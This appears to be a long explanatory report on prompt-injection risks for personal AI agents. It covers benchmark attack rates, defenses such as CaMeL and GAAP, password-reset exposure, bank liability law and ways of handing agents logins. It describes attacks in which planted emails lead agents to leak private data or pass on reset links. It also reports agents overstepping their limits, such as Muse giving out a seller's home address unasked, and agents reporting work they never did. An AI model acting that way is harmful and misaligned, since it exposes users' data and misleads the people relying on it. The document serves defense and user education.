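Google's study probably undercounts attacks. It searched for known phrases, so it would miss an attack that used new ones. The archive it searched leaves out most social media and all email, so the study would also miss a private message to one company's agent. The study supports the view that mass attacks through web pages were still amateurish in early 2026, but it provides very little evidence about targeted attacks through a mailbox.

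### How often attacks succeed

The first widely used tests used a fixed set of attacks on each agent. AgentDojo, an academic benchmark, has 97 tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and plants injections in what the agent reads. A fixed set makes a defense look better than it is, because a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from autumn 2025, showed that defenses that did well against fixed attacks could fail when attackers adapted to those defenses. AI companies have since published tests in which an automated attacker adapts and tries many times.

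Anthropic tested the version of Claude that operates a web browser against an attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Opus 4.5 and improved safeguards, about 1% of attacks succeeded. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk.

That 1% is the share of attacks that succeeded. If the successes were spread evenly, an attacker who made 100 attempts in each environment would get through at least once in about 63% of environments. That figure would be much lower if most of the successes came from a few weak environments.

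Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. VentureBeat reports February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate without safeguards would have passed 98% by the twentieth, so some test cases must have withstood every attempt. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

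Newer models do much better, at least in tests that their makers report:

| Model | Test | Conditions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, in Anthropic's own software | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Average over several environments | 3.77% |
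| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Update of October 7, 2026 | 2.87% |

Digital Applied (2026) reports the Fable 5 result and gives 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8 on the same test. The Decoder reports the two Opus 5 results. Opus 4.8 scored 5.5% on Gray Swan's test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the GPT-5.6 figure. The GPT-6 Sol figure is based on Cross's report that the model resisted 97.13% of attacks.

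Both OpenAI models did far better against direct injection, in which the person typing to the model tries to override its higher-ranking instructions. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of those attacks. The lower figure applies to an agent that reads email, because the attack arrives in the material the agent is working on.

*FrontierBreach*, an outside test by PromptArmor, found higher rates. It gives agents long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and plants attacks modeled on ones the company has discovered in real products. An attack counts as successful only if it achieves a concrete aim, such as stealing data or installing ransomware.

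| Model in FrontierBreach | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% (± 2.2) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% (± 2.9) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% (± 3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% (± 4.2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% (± 4.2) |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 15.2% (± 5.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% (± 6.7) |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% (± 4.0) |

Claude Opus 5 scores 0%, 2% or 10% depending on the test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 4% or 33%. Some of the gap may come from how the tests count successful attacks. PromptArmor labels its results "k=5", which probably means it ran each case five times. If a case counts as a failure when one attack in five succeeds, the rate will be higher than if each attempt is counted separately. PromptArmor's tasks are also longer and its attacks more recent. AI companies have an incentive to report low rates, while PromptArmor, which sells protection against these attacks, has an incentive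 to report high ones. The ranking of models is probably more trustworthy than any single percentage, and the difference between the best and the worst is large enough that the choice of model matters a good deal.

These figures don't give the probability that a particular user will lose data, as TechRepublic notes of OpenAI's results. That probability also depends on how many people attempt attacks, and an attempt costs almost nothing. If an attack works 3% of the time and someone emails it to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, about 30 agents will carry it out. The sender can then improve the wording and email the same people again.

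### What the defenses do, and what they cost

**Training** changes how the model responds to instructions in outside material. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trained it through self-play, rewarding it for successful injections. Training adds no extra step to a task and requires nothing from the user, and much of the improvement since early 2026 presumably comes from it. It is hard to tell how many tasks fail because of this training, since the user has no version of the model without it for comparison. An agent that has become too suspicious would fail without alerting the user, for instance by not answering the caterer.

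**Detectors** are separate programs, often smaller models, that check what the agent reads for injections or what it does for suspicious actions. Examples include Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Detectors also raise false alarms. Google's scan at first flagged mostly harmless articles, and a filter with the same flaw would stop an agent from reading a security newsletter.

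**Limits on outbound connections** take effect after the model has been fooled. Before ChatGPT contacts a web address, OpenAI's Safe Url check looks in the address for private information from the conversation. According to Blockchain News, the user sees exactly what ChatGPT would send and has to confirm it, or else OpenAI blocks the request. OpenAI compares this to customer service, where a customer may talk a representative into a refund but a separate system caps the amount.

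Willison found that vendors usually fixed their products by closing the route through which the data had left. There are many such routes, and it is easy to make mistakes when closing them. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting meant to reduce this kind of leak, had a flaw that has since been patched. A limit on web addresses would not have helped the woman with the caterers, because her agent leaked the prices through her ordinary email service.

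**Separating the plan from the data** is the most thorough defense. CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. The first reads the user's request, but none of the emails, and writes a short program that lists the steps of the task. The second reads the emails and extracts what the program needs, such as a date, but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and applies a fixed policy on where it may go. An instruction hidden in an email therefore cannot add a step to the program, though it can still corrupt a piece of data.

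The weakness of this design is that the program must be written before any mail is read. That works for a request like "Send Alice the file called budget", but not for "Answer anything routine", where the steps depend on what the messages ask for. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks often take unexpected turns.

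Stanley and colleagues built a system called GAAP that tries to keep the protection while letting the agent revise its plan after seeing results. GAAP compensates for this freedom by labeling every piece of private data and passing the label on to anything the agent derives from it. Before each tool call, it checks which labels the outgoing data carries and who will receive it. If the user has never allowed or refused that combination, GAAP pauses and prompts the user to decide. It also records what it has disclosed to whom, so that a passport number given to an airline keeps its label when it comes back in a booking confirmation.

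In the catering example, the hidden paragraph could completely fool the agent into searching for the quotes and writing the reply. But the two prices would carry the labels of the emails they came from, so GAAP would prompt the woman for permission before sending the contents of those emails to the third caterer. GAAP would do this without checking whether the hidden paragraph was an attack.

To test this, Stanley and colleagues ran seven attacks against 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared GAAP with an unprotected agent, a second model that judges each tool call, and Conseca, in which an isolated model writes the rules for each task.

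| System | Attacks that worked on at least one task | Completed tasks, compared with the unprotected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 7 of 7 | – |
| Second model as judge | 5 of 7 | 1 fewer of 20 |
| Conseca | 5 of 7 | Same |
| GAAP | 0 of 7 | 2 fewer of 20 |

The researchers designed this test around their own system, and it included only seven attacks. But GAAP's result doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacks were, because no model decides whether data may leave. The result is therefore stronger evidence than a low attack success rate for a trained model, provided that the software has no bugs and the labels are right.

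GAAP completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent on AgentDojo, but did 10% worse on AgentDyn. CaMeL did worse than GAAP on AgentDojo, even though the researchers ran CaMeL on the older GPT-5, which suited it better. Some of GAAP's failures came from instructions it wrote too early. In one task, it instructed a helper model to find the latest email about a password reset before there was any sign that this email came from a suspicious address. The plan then used the email without checking it.

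GAAP is also slow and expensive. Running both benchmarks cost $81 instead of $28, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. It interrupted the user 1.5 times per task, against 0.2 times for Conseca, though it asked less often as it remembered earlier answers. All of its protection depends on the user's answers, so a user who approves every disclosure has none. The researchers assumed such a user when they measured GAAP on AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

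GAAP protects only the confidentiality of data. If instructions in an email lead the agent to delete the mailbox, GAAP does not intervene, because no private data goes to an outsider. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a design like CaMeL, which also restricts the agent's other actions, but that would bring back some of CaMeL's rigidity.

Ordinary users can't add such a design to Muse or a dot because it has to be part of the harness. Willison made the same complaint about CaMeL in 2025. It can help developers, but not people who connect tools from different companies themselves. He advises those people to avoid combining all three conditions.

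### Can a better model solve the problem?

David C thinks prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable. Training, detectors and marked text are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He advises organizations to be wary of any product that claims to stop the attacks, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

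The AI companies have mostly acknowledged that they have no complete fix for prompt injection. Meta called it "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Gavish (2026) of Google wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

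The best evidence that models can resist injections is newer than most of these statements. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as nearly immune to them in Anthropic's own software, and The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved the problem for browsers. Even Meta's rule is meant to apply only until models can reliably refuse injections, which implies that they might one day.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong but limited result. The scenarios were not a random sample of possible attacks, and a real attacker chooses the attack that works best. Even with a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The same model scored 10% in PromptArmor's test, which suggests that near-immunity in one setting does not carry over to all others.

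Much of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. Training is quickly approaching the goal of making attacks rare and difficult, and David C's article predates most of that progress. But no success rate in tests can guarantee safety whatever the attacker writes, as is possible with databases, because tests cover only the attacks that somebody has thought of. Spam filters are useful without such a guarantee, but an agent's failure can do more harm than letting in one unwanted message, since the agent may send out a year of private ones.

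For that reason, David C wants designers to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. He recommends a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading the caterer's email could then draft an answer about the number of guests, but could not search the woman's mailbox for the other quotes.

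## Deciding which accounts an agent may reach

David C recommends lowering an agent's privileges whenever it opens a stranger's email. Only the harness could do that, but users decide which accounts to connect. An account the agent can't reach is safe from its mistakes and from anyone who tricks it, unless the agent can get in through another account, usually email.

### Listing what each account exposes

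Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, or IMDA, has a framework for organizations that use agents. It ties the risk to the range of actions an agent can take, how reversible they are and how autonomously the agent works. A household can apply the same test with a sheet of paper. For each account, the user notes what the agent could read, what it could change or send, whether the user could undo that, and whose information the account holds. A list might begin like this:

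| Account | Agent could read | Agent could change or send | Could the user undo it? | Whose information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main email | Years of letters, receipts, password-reset links | Send, forward or delete mail | Deletions often, for a while; sent mail no | The user and everyone who has written |
| Calendar | Appointments, places, guests | Move or cancel events, invite people | Mostly, though guests may have seen the change | The user and the guests |
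| Bank | Balances, payments | Transfer money, if the bank allows it | Often not | The user, any joint holder, people paid |
| Supermarket | Past orders, home address | Place orders | Until delivery | The household |
| Shared photos | Faces, dates, places | Delete or share albums | Deletions perhaps; sharing no | Family and friends |

An agent's access usually allows far more than the user plans to ask for. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a request to answer a single email. An agent with broad permissions may also be able to read the rest of the mailbox, the contacts, related calendar entries and local files. Even without quoting any of it, the agent could work out from the names and times whom the user writes to, how often, and when the user is likely to be away.

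An account that looks harmless can let an agent make commitments to strangers in its owner's name. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a cheap computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* reports that Meta told Robb his address was shared because of permissions he had granted when he connected his Marketplace profile.

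The entry for reading in the undo column should always be "no." Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told KSL that an agent with access to a credit card account takes in all its past transactions within a second, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Some users of Instinct reported that it still summarized their emails after they had revoked its access, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*. A user trying an agent for a week therefore shouldn't start with the account that has the most history.

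Finally, the user has to review the list as a whole, because accounts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as Shane Mac's bank and Slack accounts were. This review also shows whether the accounts together meet the three conditions of the lethal trifecta.

### Why email opens other accounts

Most online services let people reset a forgotten password through a link sent by email. Anyone with access to the inbox can request that link and use it to choose a new password. For this reason, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, calls email "particularly dangerous" in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*.

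An agent with a mailbox and a web browser could carry out all of these steps by itself. An attacker only needs it to pass on the reset link, because he can request the reset himself and use a planted email to get the agent to share the link. Read-only access doesn't prevent this, since the link is ordinary text in a message. The attack can work even if the user never connected the other account to the agent.

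Suppose a man has accounts with 40 services that all send password resets to one inbox. Twelve also require a second factor that doesn't pass through that inbox, such as a code from a phone app or a physical security key, so a reset link alone won't open them. Anyone who controls the inbox can open the other 28. These include any service that emails its second code, because the same inbox receives both the link and the code.

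He can reduce the number by opening a second mailbox, which the agent cannot reach, and making it the recovery address:

| Arrangement | Services that the agent's inbox opens |
|---|---|
| All 40 send resets to the agent's inbox | 28 |
| He moves 10 of the 12 that have a separate factor | 28 |
| He moves 10 of the 28 that don't | 18 |
| He moves all 40 | 0 |
| He moves all 40, but the new mailbox sends its own resets to the old inbox | 28 |

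The mistake in the second row is easy to make. People tend to start with their bank, but it may well be among the 12 already, in which case the count doesn't change. Adding an authenticator app to ten of the 28 accounts would help just as much as moving them.

The last row is more serious. Email providers usually ask for a backup address, and many people would enter their old one. Whoever controls the old inbox can then reset the new mailbox's password and use that mailbox to reset the passwords of the 28 services. The new mailbox needs its own second factor, or a backup address that the agent can't read. It also mustn't forward its mail to the old one.

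Moving all 40 services to another email address takes two hours, at three minutes each. It is quicker to leave them alone and give the agent a new mailbox. The user sets up a filter that forwards only what the agent needs, such as travel confirmations, and never password resets or login codes. From the start, the agent can't use its mailbox to reset the password for any of the 40 services. The drawbacks are that the agent can't search old mail and its replies come from an unfamiliar address.

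Neither arrangement protects the contents of the mail the agent does receive. A user with 18 services still at risk should also look at which ones they are. An account with a mobile phone company deserves attention before one with a recipe site, since whoever controls the phone account may be able to receive codes that other services send by text message.

### Singapore's advice to consumers

On November 6, 2026, after Muse launched in Singapore, the country's Cyber Security Agency, Government Technology Agency and IMDA issued an advisory on personal AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*, the agencies advise people to connect only the apps they need and to start with less sensitive material, such as a secondary email account. They also recommend keeping agents out of banking, government and healthcare accounts, and asking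 an employer before connecting a work account.

The agencies also warn against giving an agent card details, passwords or one-time passwords (the short codes that services send to confirm a login), or documents and messages that contain them. An agent connected to an inbox may be able to read the codes that arrive there, so the agencies suggest a separate email account for authentication messages from sensitive services. CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* reports that users of Singpass, the national digital identity, should choose passkeys and complete the login themselves.

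The agencies advise against relying only on chat instructions to limit an agent, because "these may not always be followed consistently." They want users to set permissions in both the app and the services it connects to. Chen's experiments provide good evidence for this advice, as compaction often removed typed rules. Compaction can't change the access a mail service has granted. Changing an app's own settings may not change that access either, as with ChatGPT, so the settings in both places are worth checking.

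The advisory also recommends that users find out what data the provider collects, how long it keeps the data, and whether it uses the data for training or advertising. Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse by default, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*, and SC Media reports that Instinct's terms give it a broad, perpetual license to train on users' material.

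The agencies also ask users to consider whether family, friends and colleagues would be comfortable with an agent reading their messages, and to tell recipients when an agent has written an email. A friend who wrote about an illness three years ago cannot know that an agent has now read the message and may have added it to a profile. Only the user can prevent this, and the last column of the inventory is a reminder to consider it.

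Much of the advice is easy to follow, but the warning about messages that contain passwords or codes is not. Almost every mailbox that someone has used for years has such messages, and few people will search for them all, so following the warning literally means keeping the agent out of the main mailbox.

### Hours saved against accounts withheld

Many people connect their main mailbox anyway, and they have a reasonable case. Chris Franco's agents found his unused subscriptions in ten minutes. He told CBS News that the job would have taken him hours, and that he might never have done it. He argues that people have given personal data to advertising platforms for 20 years and received only better-targeted ads in return. He thinks it is a much better deal to share that data with an agent that can help him reach his goals faster.

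Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, would like the same help but doesn't trust any commercial agent with his email, bank details or health records. He thinks the companies rushed their products to market. Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, advises people to "start narrow" and extend access as an agent earns trust. An agent can be useful without a connected account. According to The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026), Sullivan booked a rental car through an agent without giving it access to his Avis account. Bhargava uses agents to research and compare products but would never let one wire money.

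The two camps disagree less about payments than about letting agents read email. Franco compares handing an agent his card details to giving a teenager an exclusive credit card without any rules, and he thinks both would be unwise. He gives his agents strict instructions and monitors them. On email, his comparison with advertisers is fair as far as privacy goes, but an agent that reads his mailbox might also be able to reset his passwords, which an advertiser that knows his habits can't do.

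Some experts give their own agents a lot of access. Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, who founded the AI security company Gray Swan, gives his agents a fair bit of autonomy and monitors them closely with tools his company builds. Most people have no such tools, so he advises them to ask the agent to explain in plain language how it did a task. This is better than nothing, but agents sometimes report work they have not done. The password-reset problem is real, though Bhargava and Fredrikson have some interest in the public taking these risks seriously because their companies sell security.

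The disagreement over broad access depends partly on what it is compared with, as a rough calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose broad access saves someone 100 hours a year, and a serious incident would take 200 hours to repair. Compared with having no agent, broad access saves time on average unless the chance of an incident is above 50% a year, and Franco looks right by that comparison. But having no agent is seldom the only alternative. If narrow access saves 80 of those hours with almost no risk, broad access adds only 20, and the break-even chance drops to 10%. Nobody has measured the actual chance for Muse or dots. Hours are also a poor measure of some losses, such as the exposure of a friend's illness, and the friend gets none of the time saved.

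For each account, it helps to consider how much the extra access adds. Franco's task required only the receipts from his mailbox. He could have searched for them, forwarded them to a mailbox set up for the agent, and kept most of the benefit. Someone who wants an agent to answer mail all day can't do this, and for them, giving it access to the main mailbox may be worth the risk once password reset emails go to a different address.

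### What people are willing to connect

Surveys suggest that most people distinguish between accounts much as experts do. In October 2026 the fraud-prevention company SEON surveyed 2,026 US adults, 68% of whom said they used an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task. According to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*, 34% would share their calendar with an agent, 15% would share their financial information, and 32% would share nothing. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details for a purchase they had requested.

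Survey results on money depend heavily on the question. In PYMNTS's *From Assistive to Agentic AI*, a survey of 2,299 US adults in late 2025, most people had at least some interest in letting an agent handle purchases and finances, but they wanted to be able to approve, reverse or override its decisions. Interest was much lower when PYMNTS asked about letting AI manage money directly, and *The Money Prompt* reports that it fell from 20% in autumn 2025 to 16% in July–September 2026. Over roughly the same year, people increasingly connected their bank and card accounts to AI assistants. They seem to want advice from an AI that can see their accounts but can't act on them.

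People's survey answers may differ from what they allow when an app asks for permission mid-task. Banks have some evidence of actual behavior. In late October, Axios reported that US banks had found signs of agents operating inside customers' accounts. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) says that many of these agents appeared to have valid logins from the customers, though others seemed to have entered without permission. Charles Schwab's chief executive said that 10 to 20 times a week the firm blocks unauthorized agents trying to move clients' money. That is few for such a large firm, but it counts only the attempts Schwab noticed and stopped.

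Some early users pull back after a mishap, as Mac did. His case doesn't show how common that is, and people who are happy with their agents rarely make the news.

A bank may decide whether an agent can reach its customers' accounts. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Schwab and Citigroup said they did not allow outside agents to act inside customers' accounts. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* adds that JPMorgan and Citigroup still permit read-only access through approved connections, and Schwab is developing its own. One of the banks' reasons is security. Another is that agents could move idle balances to accounts that pay more interest, which by one estimate would cost banks $47 billion a year. The investor David Sacks thinks banks should support agents that customers direct, but he calls read-only access a sensible interim step and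 full access a different category of risk.

### Who pays when an agent overspends

In the SEON survey, 65% of those with an opinion thought the company behind an agent should be responsible if the agent completed a fraudulent transaction, while only 14% thought they themselves should be. US law protects users much less than this, at least when the agent misreads its instructions. The lawyer Douglas Wood told CBS News that someone who gives an agent a card has authorized it to spend, that federal law would not protect them if it overspends, and that their only remedy is to cut it off. This is largely right for debit cards and bank transfers but overstated for credit cards.

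Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorized electronic transfers from their bank account, including debit card payments. A transfer does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it their card or other means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers (eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations). *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal analysis on Mondaq, concludes that a customer who gives an agent their credentials is responsible even when it goes beyond what they intended. If a user asks for headphones under $100 and the agent pays $400 by debit card, the bank can treat the payment as authorized.

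A customer might counter that they never gave their card to a "person". CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer protection bureau's text of the rule, defines a person as a human being or an organization, and a program is neither. The bank could answer that the company running the agent is an organization, or that the customer made the payment with a tool. The first answer is weaker for OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own machine. But Mondaq's analysis regards disputes between users and their banks as largely settled in the banks' favor, so a customer would be unwise to count on winning this argument.

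Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z. A payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the law lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The buyer of the $400 headphones could refuse them and dispute the charge, and in practice the shop would bear the loss. The charge for a concert ticket for the wrong evening would be harder to dispute, because the seller delivered what the agent ordered.

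| What happens | Probable position under US rules |
|---|---|
| Agent overspends with a debit card or bank login the user gave it | Authorized, so the user bears the loss |
| Agent pays again after the user told the bank to stop accepting its payments | Unauthorized, so the legal limits apply |
| Agent overspends with a credit card the user gave it | Probably authorized, but the user may be able to dispute the goods |
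| Thief steals and uses a debit card | User loses at most $50 if they report it within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if they report it later but within 60 days of the statement |
| Thief uses a stolen credit card | User typically loses at most $50 |

Given the second row, a user who disconnects an agent that had a debit card or bank login should also tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission, because disconnecting it in its own app doesn't notify the bank. The debit limits in the fourth row come from Benton's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (2025), which adds that after the 60 days there is no limit on further losses that an earlier report would have prevented. The credit card figure is from Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*, which notes that card networks often waive even that amount.

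A payment that an agent makes after following a planted instruction falls between these rows, because the user gave the agent the card but a criminal chose the payment. Current law doesn't specifically address payments by agents, and a bank has an obvious incentive to call this one authorized.

Banks are also changing their contracts. From January 1, 2027, Chase's terms will treat everything an agent does in an account as authorized by the customer who gave it access. Wells Fargo, which permits agents at the customer's risk, adopted a similar clause on November 24, 2026. Benton explains that a bank can't use a contract to raise a customer's liability for unauthorized transfers above the legal limits. So the clauses shouldn't override the second row of the table, but they make a dispute over the first row even harder to win.

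Wood is right that nobody can sue a bot, but a user might have a claim against the company that runs it. According to Mondaq's analysis, the payment laws leave this question open, so a court would look at what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist. It is therefore worth giving the agent a written price limit and saving the conversation. If the approval screen showed the wrong item and the user tapped "approve", that would count against the user.

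British users are not much better protected. The country's competition regulator made Meta promise to use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, according to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026), but the same terms state that Muse may be inaccurate or fail to complete actions as intended. Section 75, the British law that covers credit card purchases between £100 and £30,000, may or may not apply to purchases through an AI platform. The consumer group Which? still advises paying by credit card where possible, while Singapore's agencies prefer that people not share card details at all. Users can follow both pieces of advice by letting the agent fill the basket and then making the credit card payment themselves.

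According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, American Express is the only credit card provider that currently offers protection against an agent's mistaken purchases. The article also relays a suggestion that users who let an agent pay open a separate checking account for it with a limited balance. Such an account lacks a credit card's dispute rights, but it limits the loss to its balance whatever a bank or court decides, provided that it has no overdraft and doesn't draw on the user's savings when it runs out.

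## Giving an agent a login without giving it the password

Typing the password into the chat is the quickest way to give an agent access to an account, but it is usually the worst. Some other methods hide the password from the model, and some limit what the agent can do in the account. A product may hide the password without limiting what the agent can do.

### Five ways to let an agent in

| Way in | What a mistaken or hijacked agent could do | How the user withdraws access |
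|---|---|---|
| Password typed into the chat | Anything the account allows, and reveal the password | Change the password and end open sessions |
| Password in a file the agent can read | The same, for every password in the file | Change every password in the file |
| Browser that is already signed in | Act in any account open in that browser | Disconnect the agent from the browser |
| Password manager that fills in the login | Act in the accounts the user approved, until each session ends | Clear the site's cookies and disconnect the manager |
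| Access token with a limited scope | Only what the scope allows | Remove the agent on the account provider's website |

A password typed into the chat becomes part of the text the model reads. It may stay in the conversation history, and the agent may save it to memory. If a planted instruction gets the agent to reveal it, the attacker can sign in from any computer, try the same password on other sites and perhaps lock the user out. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into a conversation.

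If a password is stored in a file, the agent could open that file during any task, and the model would then see the password. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), which covers OpenClaw, warns that without a sandbox the agent can also read the access tokens and session data that OpenClaw stores. IMDA recommends that the agent send its requests with a placeholder instead of a real key. A separate program then fetches the key from a secure vault and inserts it. Setting this up takes some technical skill.

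An agent doesn't need a password for sites where its browser is already signed in. ChatGPT's extension for Chrome can read and act on such sites, including Gmail and LinkedIn, if it has the necessary permissions, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. The table's order applies only to a single account, because a browser signed in to 30 sites may expose far more than the password for one recipe site would.

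A signed-in browser can also let an agent bypass a limit the user has set elsewhere. Suppose a man gives ChatGPT a token that can only read his Gmail, but lets it use a browser that is signed in to Gmail. Google will reject any attempt to send mail with the token, but ChatGPT could open Gmail in the browser and click "Send". OpenAI states that ChatGPT may use a connected app, its cloud browser or both for the same request.

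### What a dot can do once it has signed in

OpenAI's cloud browser did not accept logins until late August 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. OpenAI then added a secure form where users type their password. On December 2, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that a dot can also fill in a saved login from a personal 1Password vault or ChatGPT's Password Manager, if the user approves.

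Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* describes how 1Password logs an agent in. When the agent reaches a login page, it identifies itself to 1Password with a special key. 1Password tells the user which agent wants to sign in and why. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the form itself. The username and password never reach the model, so an attacker who fools the agent can't make it reveal the password.

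Hiding the password from the dot does not limit what it does once it is signed in. OpenAI says the sign-in lasts for future tasks until it expires. 1Password grants access for one session at a time, but the website decides how long a session lasts, and some sites keep people signed in for weeks. A login that the user approved on Monday for a grocery order may still work on Friday, when the dot reads a malicious web page during another task. That page could lead the dot to look through past orders or send messages from the account. Rishi Bhargava of Descope told Tom's Guide that he is particularly concerned about agents that get passwords through a vault and then operate with unrestricted access.

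OpenAI requires users to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). A dot is designed to ask before making a payment or booking. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that when a dot looks for ways to help without being asked, it has only read-only tools and can't control the browser. But during an ordinary task, none of these rules stops a dot from reading private information on a site where it is signed in.

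By default, the cloud browser asks before it opens a new site, and users can block individual sites, such as their bank's. To sign a dot out, the user opens Settings, selects "Cloud browser" and clears the site's cookies. Disconnecting 1Password prevents new logins, but cookies from earlier ones remain in the browser. Clearing cookies deletes only the browser's copy, so if someone may have stolen a cookie, the user should also end the session on the website. Many large sites allow this in their security settings.

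As of December 3, Xcelcor had found no instructions for removing a login saved in ChatGPT's Password Manager. Until OpenAI publishes some, 1Password or the secure form is the better choice.

### One-time codes and passkeys

A one-time code is less dangerous to reveal than a password because it usually works only once and expires within minutes. But a hijacked agent could pass it to an attacker who is waiting to use it.

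OpenAI's secure form accepts one-time login codes, and 1Password can fill them in along with the password. Websites ask for a code so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Keeping both in one 1Password vault is convenient, but it weakens this protection because a single mistaken approval supplies both. For an important account, the user can keep the codes in a separate phone app and enter them by hand.

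A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website has one, and the user's device or password manager keeps the other secret. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the secret key after checking the user's fingerprint, face or PIN. The device does this only for the site the passkey belongs to, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. The user also has no password to paste into a chat.

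Passkeys are hard for an agent in the cloud to use. On a laptop with no saved passkey, people can often approve the login with their phone, according to OpenAI's help page on passkeys for ChatGPT accounts. But the phone normally has to be within Bluetooth range of the computer, and a dot's computer is in a data center. OpenAI's instructions for the cloud browser mention passwords and codes but not passkeys. A dot therefore probably can't sign in to an account that accepts only a passkey, which makes passkeys a good choice for accounts the user wants to keep it out of. However, many sites still accept a password as well, and a passkey doesn't stop an agent in the user's own browser once the user has signed in.

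The ChatGPT account also needs strong protection, because anyone who gets into it could give orders to the dot and use the sites where the dot is signed in. OpenAI offers an optional setting that replaces the account's password with passkeys or physical security keys, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Introduces Password-Free Login for Millions of ChatGPT Users* (2026). Account recovery is limited with this setting, so anyone who turns it on should register a spare passkey or security key and keep the spare somewhere else.

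### Paying without revealing the card number

ChatGPT Wallet hides the user's card number from the dot, much as 1Password hides a password. However, the user has to approve every purchase, whereas one approved login can cover many tasks. OpenAI launched Wallet on November 13, 2026, for Pro subscribers in the United States, and had extended it to Plus subscribers there by December 2.

A ChatGPT Wallet user saves a card once. Before each payment, the user sees the merchant, items, total and chosen card, and approves with a check such as Face ID, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026). The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiration date, and charges the real card behind it (Help Net Security, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, 2026). The token is specific to the transaction, so it should be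 of little use to someone who steals it later (Anews, *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents*, 2026).

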